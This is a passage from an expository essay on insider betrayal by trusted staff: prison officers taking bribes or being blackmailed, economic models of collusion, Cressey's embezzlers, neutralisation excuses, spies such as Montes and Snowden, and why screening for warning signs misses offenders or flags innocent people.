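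The officer may be wrong about the 50% chance of being reported if he refuses. A prisoner who reports him loses a supplier and may also get into trouble for accepting the newspaper, so the threat could be a bluff. If the officer thought the chance of being reported was below 10%, the risk of making one delivery, he would do better to refuse. He may also be wrong to treat the charger as the last demand, since the prisoner has no reason to mention later ones. If each delivery carries a separate 10% risk, seven deliveries carry a combined risk of 52%, which is higher than the 50% risk of refusing at the start.

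The officer could also confess to his manager about the newspaper. If the manager only reprimands him, and he minds a reprimand as much as losing $2,000, he loses least by confessing. Confessing also ends the prisoner's leverage, because the manager already knows what the prisoner could reveal. The table gives the officer's expected loss from each choice under three policies. Under all three, the prison dismisses an officer it catches with the charger.

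| The officer's choice | Dismissal for the newspaper in every case | Dismissal, but a reprimand for officers who own up | Reprimand for the newspaper in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and say nothing | $30,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Bring in the charger | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Tell the manager | $60,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Under the strictest policy, the officer's best option is to smuggle. The threat of prison was meant to deter staff from small breaches, but it also gives the prisoner something to threaten them with. If the officer has no option to own up, smuggling is better for them than refusing whenever they would mind the penalty for the newspaper more than losing $12,000.

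This complicates a well-known argument about punishment. As *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* explains, Becker argued in 1968 that deterrence costs least when an enormous penalty is combined with a tiny chance of detection. That may be true when only the authorities can punish an offender. But a blackmailer can threaten the offender with the same penalty, and he knows about the offence without an audit because he took part in it.

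Leniency also has a drawback, since officers will probably bring in more newspapers if the worst that can happen is a reprimand. The policy in the middle column reduces this problem by keeping the heavy penalty for officers who hide what they did. But it works only if officers trust it. If the officer thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that his manager will dismiss him even if he confesses, smuggling the charger becomes his best option again. He also has to confess before he smuggles the charger, because afterwards he would have a much more serious breach to admit.

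### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

The honesty condition takes the size of the bribe as given, but that size depends on what the person paying it wants. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; final version published 1986) models this with three parties. The *principal* is in charge, the *agent* does the work, and the *supervisor* watches the agent and reports to the principal.

In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts for a factory, an engineer tests a sample of them, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the owner can observe every payment between the other two, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage regardless of the report. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on what the engineer finds.

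Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The worker loses money whenever the engineer reports faulty parts, so both can gain if the worker pays the engineer to report fewer. In the extreme case, where the owner learns about quality only from the engineer, the reports become worthless and the owner might as well not employ an engineer. If the owner can later observe something related to quality, such as customer complaints, tying the engineer's pay to it gives the engineer a reason to be strict.

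The principal can also reward the supervisor for each damaging report. The reward must be larger than the biggest bribe the agent would offer. That bribe equals what suppressing the report is worth to the agent, minus the cost of paying in secret. Suppose an officer finds a phone in a prisoner's cell, and the prisoner would lose privileges he values at $2,000 if the officer reported it. Getting money to the officer secretly would cost the prisoner $300, perhaps as a fee to a cousin who delivers it. He can therefore offer up to $1,700, so the officer's reward for reporting must be more than that.

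If secret payments became harder to make, so that each cost the prisoner $900, a reward of just over $1,100 would be enough. Payment apps have presumably had the opposite effect, although they also leave evidence. Doubling the prisoner's punishment would raise the required reward to more than $3,700, because he would pay more to avoid it. Tirole concludes that the danger of collusion can severely limit the incentives available to an organisation. In a prison, punishing prisoners more harshly for having phones increases the risk that the officers who find the phones will take bribes.

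An officer who is rewarded for reports could plant a phone to earn the reward, or threaten to plant one unless the prisoner pays. The 1986 model leaves out this problem because it assumes that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it.

Tirole expected most bribes to be something other than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of a Paris accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly found that foremen usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own shops. Similarly, Richard Matt gave Gene Palmer information about other prisoners as part of their dealings at Clinton prison. The guards whom Gresham Sykes studied had even less reason to report anything, because their managers judged them by how quiet their blocks were, and reporting an offence could count against them.

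A supervisor and an agent can't take each other to court over a broken secret bargain, so they need another reason to keep it. Tirole argues that long relationships provide one, because each expects to need the other again. He suggests this explains why governments rotate civil servants and firms hire outside consultants. Rotating prison staff would follow the same logic.

An agent can bribe a supervisor to stop looking as well as to file a false report. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cover bribes to stop looking, and found that the principal can ignore them when monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. Prisons probably can't ignore them, because searching a wing properly is slow and often turns up nothing. These bribes are also harder to prove, because an officer who takes money to skip a search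 has found nothing and just looks lazy, while one who finds a phone and hides the fact has told a lie that someone might expose.

### Are guards really making this calculation?

Research on prison staff links low pay to misconduct, but not necessarily for Becker and Stigler's reason. In a 2016 study of Texas prison staff, Worley and Worley concluded that some officers took less pride in their work because of poor pay, a belief that colleagues were breaking the rules and a lack of family support, and that this led them to become too close to prisoners. Worley and Worley interpreted their results using a version of relative deprivation theory, which holds that people resent having less than they think they should.

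On this account, badly paid officers break rules because they have stopped respecting the job, whereas in Becker and Stigler's model they do so because they have little to lose. The predictions differ if every other employer in the area pays even worse. A badly paid officer would then still have a sizeable job rent and, in the economic model, a good reason to stay honest, but on the first account she might break rules anyway because she felt no pride in the work. The finding about colleagues fits both accounts, because widespread rule-breaking could lower the risk of detection as well as damage morale.

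The study is fairly weak evidence for either explanation. It covers only one state's prisons, and officers who have broken rules may exaggerate how common rule-breaking is to excuse themselves. Peterson and Kim point out that earlier research on boundary violations used nonrandom samples. Many boundary violations also involve no payment, so the study is little help in understanding bribery specifically.

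Frow-Jones warns that prison staff don't just weigh costs against benefits, which is an objection to the economic approach as a whole. She adds in her review that removing a few "rotten apples" will not solve the problem. She cites evidence that officers who see their organisation as unfair are more likely to engage in wrongdoing. She also points out that under the same pressures, some people give in and others resist.

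The Lompoc case supports the objection, since it is hard to find realistic numbers that make the Betancourts' scheme worthwhile. So do all the officers who stay honest even when the formula implies that a bribe would pay. But Frow-Jones accepts that an officer's decision depends partly on how likely they think discovery is, and the chance of discovery is one of the three quantities in the honesty condition. She objects only to treating the calculation as the whole explanation, and she is clearly right.

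The simple model can be extended to include shame. Suppose an officer would feel ashamed of taking a bribe even if nobody found out, and would mind this as much as losing some sum *h*. She then refuses when *pR* + *h* is at least (1 − *p*)*b*. With a bribe of $5,000, a rent of $60,000 and a 5% risk, an *h* of $1,750 is enough. For someone with strong scruples, *h* may be so large that no realistic bribe would work.

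This addition also explains how stricter controls could backfire. *Honesty may be more efficient than incentives in organisations* (2026), the University of Technology Sydney's summary of a paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argues that many people care about honesty for its own sake and that too many incentives can signal distrust and weaken that motive. Suppose the officer's *h* is $1,800, so she refuses the bribe. Her prison then introduces searches that raise the risk of detection from 5% to 7%. The higher risk alone would make her even less likely to accept. But if the searches insult her so much that her *h* falls to $400, she will take the bribe, because at the higher risk she needs an *h* of at least $450 to refuse. It would take experiments to find out whether real searches affect anyone's conscience this much.

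The model is most useful for comparing situations. It explains why an officer who runs the search attracts larger bribes than an officer who has to get past her, and why a compromised officer may do something for free that he would once have refused to do for $5,000. It is much less useful for predicting how many officers will defect, because nobody can observe their scruples or what they believe about the risk. It also can't explain why one officer takes a bribe while a colleague with the same salary, on the same wing, reports the offer.

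## Grievance, private trouble, divided loyalty and self-justification

Two officers with the same salary, risk and offer can still differ in what they are able to excuse. The American criminologist Donald Cressey made such excuses central to his explanation of embezzlement. In *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, Cressey (1952) describes long interviews in three prisons with about 125 men who had stolen money or property in their care. He included only men who had accepted their positions in good faith, so his explanation covers how people who start out honest come to betray a trust, but it can't show what share of thieves started out honest.

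In his fullest account, *Other People's Money* (1953), Cressey concluded that three things came together before a trusted man stole. The man had a money problem that he felt unable to share with anyone. He saw that he could solve it secretly by abusing his position. He also had a way of describing the theft that let him keep seeing himself as trustworthy.

Whether someone can share a problem depends on what he thinks would happen if he told anyone. Suppose two accountants each owe $10,000. One owes it for hospital bills and asks his brother for a loan. The other lost the money gambling. His clients hired him because he seemed careful, and he fears they would leave if they found out, so he feels he has to deal with the debt alone.

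All but one of the men told Cressey that anybody in their post could have stolen just as easily. Many of those who hadn't run off with the money added that they had been on good terms with the people who were supposed to check their work. One accountant said he had learned how to embezzle from courses on how to detect it. Similarly, a prison officer who learns how visitors hide contraband also learns how to hide it.

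The men often justified their thefts as borrowing. Some independent businessmen who had spent their customers' deposits thought this was close to normal practice. Cressey asked the men in at least four ways where such ideas had come from, and in at least 80% of cases neither he nor they could identify a source. He thought the men had absorbed the ideas from the general culture, often long before the theft. To illustrate how a whole trade can share an excuse, he quoted an anthropologist's story about Burmese fishermen whose religion forbade killing animals. The fishermen said that they only put the fish on the bank to dry after a long soaking, and that if the fish died, it was their own fault.

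Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated Cressey's study with 25 men in American federal prisons for crimes committed through their work. About half of them mentioned no problem of the kind Cressey described, but the evidence for justifications was strong. In Herbig's spy files, at least half of those who spied for money had no recorded debt problem either, so many people evidently betray a trust without a secret crisis. Neither Cressey nor Klenowski and Copes interviewed employees who had stayed honest, so their work can't show how many people have a secret problem and a ready excuse but never steal.

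### Prison officers with private troubles

Worley and Cheeseman applied Cressey's idea to prison staff in *Guards as Embezzlers* (2006). Prisons entrust guards with access and authority rather than cash, but guards can misuse these too to solve a private problem. According to Frow-Jones's summary, money troubles and relationship breakdown both increase the risk. She suggests that money troubles might tempt an officer to smuggle, while a breakup might leave an officer open to a relationship with a prisoner. Worley conducted many of the Texas studies, so this may be another finding about one prison system.

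Cressey's embezzling accountant had to think of a solution to his problem himself, but a prison officer may be offered one by a prisoner. Prisoners have all day to notice that an officer looks worried. He may feel unable to tell his manager about his debts, but he can tell the prisoner who asks what's wrong, and that prisoner may know someone who will pay him to smuggle in a phone.

An institution can also make a problem harder to share. The prison service in England and Wales has anti-corruption training videos that show staff with private troubles and promise that support is available. But the staff Frow-Jones interviewed were unwilling to take their problems to the anti-corruption team because they expected to get into trouble. An officer who has brought in a newspaper and is now threatened with exposure also has a problem he can't share, even if he had none when he started the job.

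### Excuses that leave the rule standing

Gresham Sykes, the sociologist who studied how guards lose their authority, also worked with David Matza on the best-known account of such excuses. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), they tried to explain why teenagers who broke the law often seemed to believe in it. They argued that a delinquent doesn't need to reject a rule if he can find a reason why it doesn't apply this time. They called this *neutralisation* and described five forms of it. The guard's remarks in the table are invented.

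| Technique | The claim | What a guard might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Someone or something else left me no real choice | "There were two of us for ninety men. You do whatever keeps them quiet." |
| Denial of injury | Nobody is worse off | "It's a phone. He uses it to say goodnight to his kids." |
| Denial of the victim | The person who suffered deserved it | "He broke my mate's jaw. I didn't see who went into his cell." |
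| Condemnation of the condemners | The people who accuse me are no better | "The governor hides half the assaults, and she wants to discipline me over a sandwich?" |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I owed it to people who matter more to me | "You don't inform on the people who come running when you press the alarm." |

Criminologists have since added more justifications. Frow-Jones lists several that prison staff could use, including necessity ("they know where my daughter goes to school"), the claim that everyone else does it, and the claim that the amount is too small for anyone to notice.

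Some of these remarks may be true. There may be only two officers for ninety prisoners, and a prisoner may well use a smuggled phone to talk to his children. But he can also use it to arrange a drug delivery, and an officer who has decided the phone is for family calls has no reason to think about that. Even a true remark can serve as an excuse if it keeps the officer's attention on the facts that make the act look acceptable.

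An officer may also learn the excuse from colleagues. Frow-Jones draws on Ashforth and Anand's (2003) model of corruption in organisations, in which a wrongful practice becomes routine and colleagues teach it to newcomers along with the excuses for it. For example, a new officer might hear on his first day that "nobody writes that up here". Cressey described something similar in business, where a beginner might have to accept a dishonest practice or lose out to competitors who did.

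### Whether the excuse comes first

According to the theory, an excuse has to come before the act because its purpose is to remove a deterrent, the guilt a person expects to feel about doing something they think is wrong. An excuse that a smuggler thinks up a week later can ease the guilt, but it can't explain why the expected guilt didn't stop them. *Catching neutralizations* describes neutralising as lowering the moral threshold in advance.

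The convicted men Cressey interviewed had possessed the necessary skill all along, and many had held their posts for years before they stole. He asked them why they hadn't done it earlier, and concluded that a man stole only once he had applied a phrase such as "borrowing" to his own conduct. That fits the theory, which requires the justification to come before the theft. But it relies on what the men remembered of their thoughts from before their arrest, and they had had months or years to find a flattering version by the time he interviewed them.

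The criminologist Travis Hirschi suggested in 1969 that excuses mostly come after the offence, when the offender feels bad and finds a reason why it wasn't so terrible. Testing this means asking people about their attitudes before any offence and again later. Studies that do this have found only limited support for the idea that excuses come first, though a study of violence by Robert Agnew (1994) found stronger support.

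The Buckley Hall case offers rare evidence from before an arrest. In their messages, the prisoner Dil Nawaz and the officer Jai Gascoyne excused their relationship on the grounds that she wasn't smuggling drugs. This is a nearly textbook case of denial of injury, and they didn't invent it for the judge. But they were already in the relationship when they wrote the messages, so these don't show that the excuse came before it.

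The dispute matters less than it seems to for a series of offences, because an excuse that comes after the first offence still comes before the second. An officer might bring in a newspaper on impulse, decide that evening that the rule is silly, and find it easier to bring in a phone charger the following month. Welsh and colleagues explained the results of their cheating experiment in much the same way. The order matters most when someone's first betrayal is large, as when a clerk sells a secret file after a spotless career. If Hirschi is right about that clerk, listening for excuses before the sale would reveal nothing.

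The criminologist William Minor pointed out in 1981 that a person with no moral objection to an offence needs no excuse for it. Volkan Topalli (2005) found the reverse pattern among street criminals, who made excuses for behaving well because kindness threatened their reputation. Frow-Jones thinks that staff who join a prison to make money from corruption may resemble these criminals. She calls such staff *predatory* offenders and distinguishes them from *unintentional* ones, who drift over a boundary through naivety or personal difficulties and are afraid to admit it. Her third type, the *disillusioned* offender, starts with ordinary morals and loses faith in the job.

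### Grievance

When disillusioned officers make excuses, they often complain about their employer. Frow-Jones surveyed and interviewed staff at two men's prisons in England and Wales and found that they felt undervalued by their managers and the public. They had reason to, since assaults on staff across all prisons in England and Wales rose from 2,848 in 2010 to 7,356 in the year to September 2022, while experienced colleagues left. One officer said that the job had once been secure, well paid and something to be proud of, and that she wasn't surprised by the amount of corruption now.

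A grievance can help someone excuse a betrayal by discrediting the people who would condemn it and by making the proceeds look like something the employer owed. But most disillusioned staff never go that far. Frow-Jones describes many who just do as little as possible, although she also counts turning a blind eye as corruption. Her three types are based partly on what staff believed about their colleagues, and 60% of those who answered her survey thought that corrupt staff mainly wanted money.

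Psychologists study this kind of grievance as *organisational justice*, which means how fair employees think their organisation is. They usually divide it into the fairness of outcomes such as pay and promotion (distributive justice), of the procedures that decide them (procedural justice), and of how managers treat people (interactional justice). An officer who misses a promotion might accept the result if the panel followed its own rules and someone explained the decision.

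The most direct evidence about prison officers' misconduct comes from Ghana. Boateng and Hsieh (2019), in *Misconduct Within the "Four Walls"*, surveyed 169 officers in five prisons and looked at how many misconduct complaints each had received. Officers who saw outcomes as fair had lower odds of complaints, as did those who felt well treated in person. The third dimension of justice in the study made no significant difference. Frow-Jones relied on this study when she wrote that officers who see their organisation as unfair are more likely to do wrong.

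The result also fits the opposite explanation. The survey recorded attitudes and complaints at one time, and an officer who has just been through a disciplinary hearing will probably think the prison is less fair. Managers might also pursue more complaints against officers they dislike. And complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, especially the kind that both parties want to hide. For example, a prisoner who gets a phone from an officer has no reason to complain about him.

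Boateng and Hsieh's companion paper from the same year, *Explaining Job Satisfaction and Commitment Among Prison Officers*, used a random survey of 200 officers, also in five Ghanaian prisons. It found significant support for the idea that fairness makes officers more satisfied and more committed. The two papers may well draw on the same survey, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Ghana's officers are also poorly paid and housed, and fairness might matter more or less where conditions are better. *Do fairness and equity matter?*, which surveyed 1,200 officers in one American state's prisons, likewise found that fairness was among the leading predictors of job stress and commitment, but stress and commitment are very different from smuggling.

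Research on employees in general gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. *Employee Age Alters the Effects of Justice on Emotional Exhaustion* cites meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that put the correlation between fairness and workplace deviance between −0.22 and −0.32. Squaring those figures suggests that differences in perceived fairness go along with about 5% to 10% of the variation in misbehaviour. That is a respectable share for a single attitude, but most of the variation is related to other things. "Deviance" here also includes minor misbehaviour, so the link with serious betrayal could be weaker or stronger.

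It also isn't clear that unfairness works by supplying an excuse. *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance* treats anger as the link between injustice and misbehaviour, and a person's readiness to switch off their moral standards as something that changes the strength of the effect. The study of employee age points instead to exhaustion, because worn-out people find it harder to restrain themselves. An angry officer might defect by letting a parcel through to spite the governor, while an exhausted one might let it through in a lapse, without checking it. A correlation between unfairness and "deviance" could include both.

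### Acting from conviction

An officer who uses one of Sykes and Matza's excuses still accepts the rule and wants an exception. Someone who defects from conviction thinks the institution is doing wrong, at least on this matter, and that obeying it would be wrong. The economic model in the previous section can include shame as a reason not to take a bribe. A person acting from conviction would be ashamed of staying loyal, so better pay and a fairer manager might make no difference.

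Among the Americans in Herbig's files who began spying since 1990, divided loyalties were the second most common motive, after money. A gatekeeper's competing loyalty can be to another country, to the public or to a group of prisoners. People who oversee AI could conceivably develop such a loyalty to an AI system.

Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, passed secrets to Cuba for about 16 years until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She had agreed to help the Cubans before she joined the agency, which makes her one of the few known spies who did not begin the job honestly. She took almost no money beyond expenses. In 2002 a judge sentenced her to 25 years in prison. At the sentencing she told the court, "I obeyed my conscience rather than the law", and said that American policy towards Cuba was cruel and unfair.

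Many people who would never defend Montes share her opinion of American policy toward Cuba. Large majorities in the United Nations General Assembly have repeatedly called for an end to the American embargo. Someone who believes that a powerful country is harming a weak one may feel a duty to help the weak one defend itself. The case against her is that she revealed the identities of four American undercover officers to a foreign intelligence service, and advised her own government on Cuba while secretly working for the Cuban side. Because she acted in secret, nobody in the United States could debate her reasons or limit what she gave away.

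Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave a large number of secret files to journalists in 2013. The files revealed, among other things, that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, which also covers spies like Montes. He went to Russia, which later made him a citizen. Herbig treats leaks as one of five types of espionage and includes Snowden's case under that type.

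Snowden's defenders say he was loyal to the public, which the agency is supposed to serve. They have strong evidence on the bulk collection of phone records. Citizens could not object to the programme while it was secret, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. Congress ended the bulk collection a month later.

Snowden's critics reply that the phone records were a small part of what he took. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the files had nothing to do with individual privacy and that the leak had done enormous damage to national security. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, has disputed the report's accuracy. The two sides also disagree about whether Snowden tried to object internally. He says he raised concerns with colleagues and superiors, but the NSA said it could find only one email, which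 asked a question about the law.

One way to separate the two cases is by who receives the secrets. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, writes that the vocabulary is in flux. Her working definition of espionage is secretly giving classified information to a party that the spy knows is working against their country, and she defines leaking as making it public without authority. She calls both "spying" because in both an insider deliberately abuses their access. The distinction has some moral weight. Journalists usually ask the agencies for comment before they publish, and sometimes hold a story back, while Montes's Cuban handlers had no reason to protect American lives. But hostile governments can also read a leak once it is public.

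Wilder also describes a dispute about whether officials have the standing to condemn leakers. A 2013 *Harvard Law Review* article argued that senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from them, and that lax enforcement helps democracy more than it harms security. A reply in the same journal said that the harm was real and that legal, technical and political obstacles prevented the government from stopping it. Whichever article is right, a junior employee who watches superiors leak for advantage can easily condemn the condemners.

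That makes conviction hard to tell apart from self-justification, because sincere people and self-justifying ones both say they served something higher. Wilder warns that someone who mainly wants revenge or admiration can find an online audience that will tell them they are acting for the greater good. Signs of sincerity include taking only the files that bear on the alleged wrong, refusing payment, trying to object internally and accepting a trial. None of these is conclusive. Montes took almost no money and still betrayed colleagues, and an honest whistleblower might flee because they expect an unfair trial.

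Sincerity doesn't settle whether the act was right, either. Montes and Snowden both defected, but whether to call that treachery or conscience depends on what the institution was doing, what harm the disclosure caused and whether there was a less damaging way to object. On those grounds, the case for Snowden's disclosure of the bulk collection of phone records is much stronger than the case for anything Montes is known to have passed on, but it doesn't cover every file he took.

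## Why warning signs are missed

Ana Montes, Cuba's spy in the US Defense Intelligence Agency, reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during one crisis, and she had alienated other analysts in her field. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, give both as examples of worrying behaviour in a spy. Both look suspicious now that we know she was spying, but plenty of loyal analysts also walk out of meetings and annoy their colleagues.

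### The Critical Pathway

The best-known model of how a trusted employee becomes dangerous is the *Critical Pathway to Insider Risk*, which Shaw and Sellers set out in a 2015 article. In this model, a person brings some vulnerability to the job, comes under stress and shows signs of trouble that others can see. The organisation then ignores the problem or makes it worse, and the person acts. The table applies the model to Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010.

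| Stage | What it covers | Manning's case, according to Shaw and Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Illness affecting judgement, a difficult personality, past rule-breaking, risky contacts | Long-standing links with hackers |
| Stress | Personal, professional or financial trouble | Family break-up, lost jobs, problems in the Army |
| Concerning behaviour | Conduct at work that breaks rules or worries people | A YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility, a violent reaction to performance counselling |
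| Poor response | Ignoring the problem, investigating it badly or escalating it | The Army deployed her against psychological advice, and later took her weapon but left her access to secrets |
| Hostile act | Preparation, then the act itself | Offers to two news organisations, then the leak |

People can leave the path at any stage if their circumstances improve or a manager handles the problem well, but a clumsy manager can push them further along it. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that fired its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that security staff had humiliated him. His explanation is plausible, though he had an obvious reason to blame someone else.

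Most of the evidence for the separate stages comes from counting things in the lives of known offenders. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders who gave protected information to a foreign government had first had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, a stressful workplace or trouble with other people. Most honest employees would probably also have at least one of these experiences over a few years.

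Shaw and Sellers also write that normal, well-adjusted people don't commit hostile insider acts. That is hard to reconcile with the spies who had looked unremarkable to the CIA's psychologists. The claim also becomes true by definition if betrayal counts as proof of poor adjustment. The model fits Thomas Dolce, an Army employee who did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, but it is a poorer fit for someone who calmly decides that the institution is in the wrong.

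It is much less clear whether the Pathway can identify people in advance. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the research for the US Department of Defense and found solid evidence that personal predispositions are related to insider attacks. But few studies contain psychological data on insiders, and those that do often rely on assessments made after the attack. The preface calls the Pathway a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model.

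In a pilot study, the model's developers gave risk scores to three groups. Employees believed to be honest averaged 14.8, employees referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7. The model predicts this pattern, but so does a simpler explanation. Investigators have usually searched through a known offender's whole life, so that person's file contains far more to score than an ordinary employee's. For a convincing test, researchers would have to score a large workforce, then wait to see who defected. Because defectors are so rare, this might take many thousands of employees and many years.

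Shaw reports in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* that practitioners have expanded the model to include stresses on whole organisations and communities, such as mergers and the Covid-19 pandemic. These may help a manager see when risk is rising, but they can't by themselves distinguish one employee from colleagues under the same stress. Shaw's work on disgruntlement looks more useful for that. He defines disgruntlement as expressing much more anger, blame and sense of victimhood than one's peers. He reports that it separates employees who have shown signs of insider risk from those who are merely unhappy, though most people who show such signs may never defect.

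### What others noticed about 83 offenders

Jaros and colleagues counted the warning signs for each of the 83 people in the Resource Exfiltration Project, their study of material taken from the Defense Department. All the arrests came after November 1985, and all the convictions came by the end of 2017.

The 83 offenders fit no demographic profile, except that 79 were men. They were between 15 and 66 years old when they started. Some had only a high school education, and seven had doctorates. Even the proportion of men is hard to interpret, because more than half of the offenders were serving in the armed forces, where most people are men.

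All 83 had breached the government's security-clearance guideline on handling protected information, but that breach was usually the crime itself. Jaros and colleagues point out that it is probably too late to intervene by then. The guideline on finances might have given earlier warning, but it helped little. Money was a motive for 40 people, yet only nine had been unable or unwilling to pay their debts.

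The researchers also looked for ten signs from behavioural threat assessment, a method that schools and employers use to prevent violence. At least one appeared in 65 cases, or 78%.

| Sign | People (of 83) |
|---|---|
| Someone noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest | 32 |
| The offender told somebody who was neither an accomplice nor a handler | 21 |
| An event at work, such as a demotion, contributed to the decision | 20 |
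| The offender prepared for being caught, for example by getting a foreign passport | 16 |
| The offender planned the removal, for example by inventing a cover story | 15 |
| The offender showed worrying interests, for example in surveillance equipment | 12 |
| The offender chose or kept a job for the purpose | 9 |
| Trouble with a partner contributed to the decision | 8 |
| A personal loss, such as a death or bankruptcy, contributed to the decision | 4 |
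| An event such as losing custody of a child contributed to the decision | 0 |

Somebody noticed something in 32 cases, or 39%. That figure is a better guide than the 78% to what people could see at the time, because the 78% includes signs that colleagues would rarely know about, such as a secretly obtained foreign passport. The 78% therefore doesn't show that alert colleagues could have stopped that many offenders. Even the 39% covers the whole period before the arrest, so in some cases the first person to notice may have done so after years of theft.

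In 23 of those 32 cases, someone reported what they had seen. We can't conclude that people report most of what worries them, because a report makes an arrest more likely and the study includes only people who were caught. Cases where colleagues noticed something and kept quiet may be missing from it. The 21 people who told an outsider, usually a friend or a colleague, are probably over-represented for the same reason.

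The study also had no comparison group of honest staff, and part of its method would not have worked on one. Coders counted a demotion as a sign only if it had contributed to the decision to take the material, so the same demotion would not have counted for a loyal employee, who made no such decision.

With ten possible signs, many people will show at least one by chance. If each sign appeared independently in 14% of honest employees, 78% would show at least one, the same share that Jaros and colleagues found among offenders. The actual share of honest employees must be lower, since they have no thefts to plan or confess, but nobody has measured it.

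### Why the signs look clear afterwards

An investigator looking back at a case starts with one name and gathers everything about that person. Before the arrest, a manager has hundreds of names and only a few facts about each. Suppose a prison officer gets divorced, buys an expensive car and keeps swapping shifts to work on the same wing. The personnel office knows about the divorce, colleagues have seen the car, and the swaps are in the rota. The three facts seem connected once the police find drugs in his locker, but until then each has an innocent explanation and nobody has put them together.

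Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem worth mentioning. Nobody would have recorded Montes's exit from the meeting as a sign of espionage if she had turned out to be loyal. Shaw and Sellers used her as an example of visible warning signs, but the Pathway's developers have since described her as operating without drawing attention. Both descriptions are defensible, which shows how little a colleague could have learned from her behaviour at the time. Shaw and Sellers warn that hindsight often makes warning signs seem obvious, and that people rarely miss a threat just because they overlooked clear clues.

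### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent test would mostly flag innocent people, because so few employees defect. If ten of an institution's 10,000 staff are defecting, a test that catches 90% of defectors and wrongly flags 5% of honest staff would flag nine defectors and about 500 honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

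Only nine of the 509 people flagged are defectors, or about one in 57. The test is still informative, because a randomly chosen employee had only a one in 1,000 chance of being a defector. But if the institution dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 56 honest people for each defector it removed, and it would still employ the one defector the test missed.

Catching that last defector would hardly improve the odds, because only ten of the 510 people flagged would be guilty. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the flagged employees to be defectors, the test could wrongly flag at most nine honest employees, or about 0.09% of them.

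The same test would be more useful where defection is more common. The police estimate leaked in 2006 implied that about one in 50 prison staff in England and Wales was corrupt. At that rate, 10,000 staff would include 200 defectors. The test would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 490 honest people, so about 27% of its alarms would be correct. A warning sign in a prison may therefore deserve much more attention than the same sign in an intelligence agency.

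How many false alarms an institution can accept also depends on how it responds to them. Suspending 500 people needlessly would be a disaster, though talking to them about their workload might do little harm. Shaw says the full version of the Pathway's scoring tool takes about two hours for each new case, so scoring all 509 people would take more than 1,000 hours. If investigators treated the honest people among them badly, they would also add to the stress and grievance that, according to the Pathway, can lead to betrayal.

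Frequent false alarms can also make people stop checking. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, in 2012. They set off several detectors as they went through four fences, then hammered on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, although it was not yet dawn.

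### Fort Hood

Some signs are so rare among honest staff that the rarity of betrayal is a poor reason to ignore them. Bunn and Sagan's main example is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead and wounded 29 at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. His crime was very different from smuggling or espionage, but the people around him also had to decide whether to act on what they knew. For years he had justified suicide bombing and defended Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and superiors. An FBI-run counterterrorism task force in San Diego also had emails between him and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki.

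Hasan was then working at Walter Reed, an Army hospital. Removing an officer on security grounds took a lot of time and work, and the Army was short of officers of his rank and wanted to keep psychiatrists. Some colleagues feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for political statements would look discriminatory. He was also about to move to Fort Hood, so people at Walter Reed would soon be rid of him even if they did nothing. Service members used the phrase "packaged for export" for when a command gave a poor performer good reviews so that another command would take him.

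All of Hasan's formal evaluations were positive, although he did his job very badly. The Army kept more detailed files locally but destroyed them when an officer moved on.

The San Diego task force wanted an investigation. Its counterpart in Washington had jurisdiction but considered the case less urgent, and each office thought the other was monitoring Hasan's later emails. The Washington office checked only his evaluations, and nobody interviewed him or spoke to his colleagues. A Washington official decided, based on the evaluations, that the emails were part of a research project and did not tell Hasan's superiors about them.

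So the reviews that his superiors had written to avoid trouble became the evidence that cleared him. They may have thought a generous review was harmless because they knew what he was really like. The official in Washington could not have known how little the reviews meant without asking someone who had worked with him.

The worry about discrimination was partly reasonable, because almost all Muslim officers were loyal and Hasan's religion would have been a useless warning sign. But his defence of suicide bombing and his emails to a terrorist were evidence about him in particular, and his superiors could have acted on them without considering his faith. Amy Zegart, the political scientist whose research Bunn and Sagan drew on, argued that stopping such an officer "was not asking the impossible". She too had the benefit of hindsight, but a phone call to Walter Reed would have taken almost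 no effort.

### Why colleagues stay silent

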